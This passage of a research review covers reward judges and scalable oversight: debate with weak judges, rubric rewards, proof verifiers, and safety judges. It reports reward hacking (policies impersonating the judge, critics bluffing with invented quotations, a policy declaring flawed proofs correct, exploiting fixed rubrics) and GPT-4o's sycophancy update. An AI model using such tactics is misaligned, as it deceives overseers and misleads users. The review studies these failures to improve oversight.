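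The May 2026 paper covers programming problems and the logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics. The table gives macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
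|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
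| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The first row is the most encouraging for scalable oversight because Gemini 3 Flash judged solutions very well with a critic's help, even though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself. In the first three rows, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain on code to 7 points. Adding a second, independent defender did not close the gap on code, so the extra text alone doesn't explain debate's advantage there.

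In mathematics, debate's apparent gain comes partly from comparing it with a one-sided defence, which made every judge perform worse than it did with the solution alone. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate helped only the strongest Qwen pair, by 5 to 7 points. Rebuttals added little in any row, so a developer could stop after one critique.

Where debate worked in the May experiments, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, the false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions. In all of these cases, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held for gpt-oss on code. Its critic was slightly worse than the judge alone, and the judge did its own checking in only 31% of the correct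 verdicts that the researchers reviewed, down from 82% under consultancy. Five pairs of models are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions.

One reader of the update objected that this setup is a grader with extra scaffolding rather than a debate, because the critic may agree and neither side tries to win. The objection matters for oversight because a strong policy in training would have a clear incentive to win.

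### Training the debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win also made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues extended this idea to a policy that must also solve the problem. They used the same Gemini policy and weaker judge as in their experiment without debate, where accuracy rose and then fell.

The policy acts as both proposer and critic. The proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic argues against it under a word limit of 50 to 150 words. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The answer key is used only to measure the results.

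With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more valuable in practice than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, nearly all of the policy's solutions eventually included comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The policy trained with a critic still skipped steps but didn't write such comments.

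The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this unless something restrains the players. A word limit restrains them, but it also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

To imitate a larger gap in capability, they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, such as inventing quotations from the solution. A single critique no longer kept this judge reliable, but when the proposer could also reply, accuracy came close to what the stronger judge had achieved with one critique. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when models are trained than they did for the prompted models of Elasky and colleagues, because a trained critic makes more claims that need an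 answer.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to pass the strong model's knowledge on to a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key and kept the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the weak judge of the correct verdict, either because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge seldom changed its mind.

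To study such training with less compute, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection in place of reinforcement learning. Its researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. The debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the judges were weaker models that gave direct verdicts. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy when the judge first read a critique of each solution.

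Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary tests that a critic with fixed weights was no better than no critic. But the two methods differ, because only a policy in training can learn to exploit what a fixed critic overlooks.

### Where correct verdicts would come from

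Reinforcement learning improves a reasoning judge only if someone knows which of its verdicts are correct, and that knowledge is scarce beyond human level. Classifier heads need labels too, although the scarcity is often raised as an objection to reasoning judges in particular. In tests by Lee and colleagues, heads needed more labels than reasoning judges did.

Developers can train a judge on work that people or programs can check and hope the skill carries over. The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Su and colleagues, training a judge on mathematics helped it judge code but not safety. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on weak models' answers always lost accuracy on stronger models' answers.

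Machines can also supply the labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful weak labels for training step-scoring judges in biology, and the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs, use repeated automated checks to label new proofs. Le and colleagues tested SEAM, in which a strong model writes reasons based on stated principles and a weak model then chooses the label. After training on HelpSteer3 labels produced this way, a Llama head beat its weak teacher by 10 and 6 points on two unfamiliar datasets but fell 16 points behind it on HelpSteer3 itself. The labels seem to reflect general principles at the expense of HelpSteer3's particular standards.

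Debate can get around the shortage of known answers, because the judge may need no training on the task. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues both used fixed models as judges. A developer still needs some known answers to test whether the critic is better than the judge, but a few hundred may be enough, while training a judge usually takes thousands. None of these experiments trained a classifier head and a reasoning judge on the same weak labels, so they do not show which makes better use of such labels.

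### Whether the written reasons drive the verdict

People can read a generative judge's reasons, but those reasons help little if something else determined the verdict. The debate transcripts offer a rough test of this. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did its own check in 98% of the correct debate verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. If those checks decided the verdicts, a mistaken critic should do limited damage.

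The damage was large. That judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B it fell from 0.903 to 0.564, and for Qwen3-4B from 0.775 to 0.522. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify everything. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would do worse anyway, so the drop overstates the critic's influence. Even so, a check in a judge's transcript is weak evidence that the check determined the verdict. In Gozel's example, too, the judge described the faulty line correctly and then cited it in support of a perfect score.

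Written reasons can be useful even when they don't explain the verdict. If a critic or judge names an input on which a program fails, anyone can check by running the program on it. Changes in the text can also be a sign that a policy is hacking its judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the policy learned to hack it. A developer who logged the replies could have noticed this without knowing any correct answers. With a classifier head or an implicit reward, the developer would have seen only rising scores.

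### Judges that share the policy's habits

A judge may also prefer answers like its own. Elasky and colleagues list this *self-enhancement bias* among the known failures of language-model judges, along with preferences for longer answers and for answers in certain positions in the prompt. Implicit rewards have this bias by design, because a model's likelihood measures how likely it is to write the answer itself. Gorbett and Jana's comparison of OLMo and Qwen shows how much worse the results can be when a model is asked about its own work.

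For generative judges, it is less clear whether sharing the policy's model family makes a judge easier to fool. In Zhou's self-play experiment, acceptance of wrong answers rose much more when the model judged itself than when a Llama model was the judge. Wang's results cover judges from three families that started out about equally good, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.84. After training, a Qwen2.5 policy had used up 82% of the remaining room for error of a judge from its own family, compared with 67% for the Llama judge and 85% for the OLMo judge, so belonging to the policy's family did not by itself make a judge easier to fool.

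Choosing a judge from another family is still a sensible and easy precaution. Elasky and colleagues used judges and critics from the same family throughout, and they suspect the two often fail on the same questions. A critic from another family might raise objections that both the policy and the judge would miss. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different families still shared many errors. If every available model learned the same misconception from similar training data, changing the judge's family would not reveal it.

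## What developers report using in training

Most of the experiments so far used policies much smaller than commercial models. Developers' technical reports show which judges they use at full scale, and for which tasks.

When a program can check a model's work, developers use one to set the reward. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for reasoning and agent tasks, and extends it to images. When the policy has to count objects, for instance, a program sets the reward by comparing the policy's count with the correct one.

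Other tasks need a judge, and developers have used different kinds. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a classifier head in 2022, and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) still describes a reward model trained on human preferences to give each answer a single score. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a generative judge that uses rubrics to reward answers on hard-to-verify tasks, instead of such a model. The judge is the policy itself, which reinforcement learning trains both to answer and to judge.

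Moonshot also trained Kimi K2.5 with generative judges on general tasks, and it uses them for coding and search agents in addition to checked rewards. Tests can show whether a program works, while a judge scores how helpful the reply is or how good the result looks. The newer *Kimi K3* (2026) again uses reinforcement learning for general, agent and coding tasks, but its abstract does not mention a judge.

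None of these developers reports using DPO's implicit reward to judge another policy; DPO more often serves to train the policy itself. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o as a generative judge to rate answers, trained the policy with DPO on pairs of those answers, and then applied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The implicit reward was used only in that policy's own training.

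### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks are hard to reward because, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) explains, good answers must satisfy several competing demands and there is usually no reference answer. A rubric lists those demands separately. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which a judge scores each criterion $c_k$ and the reward is a weighted sum:

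$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Suppose a rubric for short stories gives a weight of 0.5 to following the prompt, 0.3 to a coherent plot and 0.2 to vivid language. A story that scores 1, 0.5 and 1 gets a reward of 0.85, and the developer can see that the story lost 0.15 on plot, which a classifier head's single number would not show.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such system in detail. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the same model, acting as critic, ranks them by comparing pairs. Ranking avoids the problem that *RRC* found with verdict probabilities, which barely distinguish one good answer from another. The critic uses core rubrics that express Moonshot's general values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of prompt. The critic may weigh these criteria against its own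 prior preferences, so the written rubrics do not fully determine the verdict.

Moonshot first trained its critic to judge using preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the critic on the policy's answers to checkable tasks, and expects the critic to get better at judging subjective tasks too. Moonshot's description of the method includes no experiment that isolates this effect, and Su and colleagues' mixed results on transfer between subjects give some reason to doubt that the improvement carries over.

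Rubrics alone do not prevent reward hacking. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which studies short fiction and health questions, reports that a policy trained against a fixed rubric learns to exploit it. The paper also warns against using the model itself, or a fixed reward model, as the judge. DeepSeek uses the policy as the judge, but this judge isn't fixed because it trains along with the policy. DeepSeek describes its scoring as highly robust and says the method performs better with few human annotations, but gives no comparison with a scalar reward model.

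Moonshot uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a length limit, and a language model to judge subtler instructions. It also checks for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instructions. For Kimi K2.5, it adds alternative rubrics for different contexts so that the policy does not adapt to a single one. This should help against tricks that exploit one criterion, but it may help less against deceptive answers like those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which could work under every rubric.

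### A judge for mathematical proofs

An answer key is of limited use for proofs, because a policy can reach the right number through a wrong argument and many proof problems have no final number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a reasoning judge, which they call a verifier, to grade proofs without a reference solution.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote and repeatedly revised solutions, and mathematicians graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. The verifier then learned through reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and give one of the same three grades. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $\hat s$, a correctly formatted analysis earns

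$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |\hat s - s|$$

Giving a 1 to a proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.5, and giving a 1 to a fatally flawed proof earns nothing.

Because this reward depends only on the verdict, it does not stop the verifier from inventing faults. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, on experts' scores of the quality of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with invented reasons could earn nothing.

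With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and the quality scores, so the rise may overstate the real improvement. The unchanged accuracy suggests that more truthful criticism did not lead to better verdicts, but it should still help wherever the criticism is used, including when the policy revises a proof.

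The policy has to write a proof and then evaluate it. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to do both tended to declare its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore reward the self-evaluation too:

$$R = 0.76\,\hat s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |p - \hat s|\big)\,m$$

Here $p$ is the grade the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verification score of its self-evaluation. The table shows the reward when $m = 1$.

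| Verifier's grade | Policy's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The policy gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it if the verifier has found the flaw. If the verifier misses it, a flawed proof presented as perfect can get the full reward. The policy therefore learns to agree with the verifier, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is right.

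As the policy improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to grade its proofs. The researchers gradually automated this work as well:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority of its checks must confirm the fault.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest grade, that grade becomes the label. If no fault survives the checks, the label is 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

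This procedure completely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure for the agreement.

Repeated analysis helps only with faults that the verifier sometimes finds. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular fault, at least one of eight independent analyses will find it 83% of the time. If the verifier never recognizes that kind of fault, all eight miss it, the proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier trains on that wrong label. The policy is likely to miss the same kinds of faults, because in each round the researchers train the verifier first and then turn a copy of it into the policy.

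The final grading by experts is therefore important. For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then refines the best proofs until one passes all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs for 24 competition problems and judged 20 fully solved. These included five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, above the best human score of 90.

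The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier rarely approved wrong proofs at the end of a long search, although 24 problems are a small sample. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs and only DeepSeek's policy had been trained to satisfy it.

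DeepSeek has since combined this kind of judge with a stricter one, a program that checks formal proofs. In one test in *DeepSeek-V4*, the model writes informal solutions and keeps those that pass its own verification. An agent then uses these to guide a proof in the formal language Lean, and the solution counts only if the program accepts that proof. The model's errors in judging the informal solutions can therefore waste effort but cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

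### Judging safety against written rules

Whether an answer is safe depends partly on rules that the developer chooses. A generative judge can read those rules, while a classifier head has to learn them from labelled examples.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) combined a language model judge with a separate preference model. The judge chose the less harmful of two answers based on a written principle, and its choices became training data for the preference model, which then supplied the reward.

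In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a judge with access to the company's safety specification. A model that also had the specification in its prompt wrote reasoning and answers, and the judge selected the good ones. The researchers then trained a model on these examples with the specification removed from the prompt, so that it had to learn the rules. During reinforcement learning, the judge scored new answers against the specification. The researchers hid the model's reasoning from the judge, because rewarding reasoning that looks safe could teach a model to write deceptive reasoning.

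This training does not remove all unsafe behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model and tries to reduce it when the model is in use. If that is right, a more accurate judge may not be enough to fix the problem.

Moonshot describes a related method for Kimi K2. One model writes prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, for instance through role-play, and revises them repeatedly. A judge with a rubric for the task then decides whether the attack succeeded. To improve factual reliability, Moonshot also trained a judge to look for sentences with claims that the available documents don't support. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* calls this judge a reward model but does not say whether it uses a head or writes its verdicts.

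### A change in the reward that reached users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

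The usual tests had not revealed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model. The trial was a poor check on a reward based on ratings, because users who give flattery a thumbs-up may also prefer a flattering model. An independent check would have had to judge answers by something other than whether users liked them.

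OpenAI does not say what kind of judge produced the main reward or how it turned the ratings into scores. The episode shows how a poorly chosen reward can affect users, but it is not evidence for one type of judge over another.

### What adoption can show

DeepSeek and Moonshot's use of generative judges shows that these judges are practical at full scale, even though they take more compute to run, and work well enough to help train strong models. Developers may also prefer them for reasons unrelated to generalization. *DeepSeek-V4* says that a scalar reward model requires extensive human annotation. A developer can revise a rubric without collecting new preferences, and doesn't have to maintain a separate model if the policy also serves as the judge.

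None of this shows that generative judges generalize better. Pan and colleagues point out that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the training algorithm, the data and the way answers are sampled. DeepSeek-V4, for example, also has a new base model and a new final stage of training, in which a single model learns to match the token probabilities of more than ten specialist models. The judges' scores affect the released model only indirectly, through the specialists. Good benchmark results don't show how much the choice of judge contributed, or whether a classifier head trained on the same labels would have done as well.
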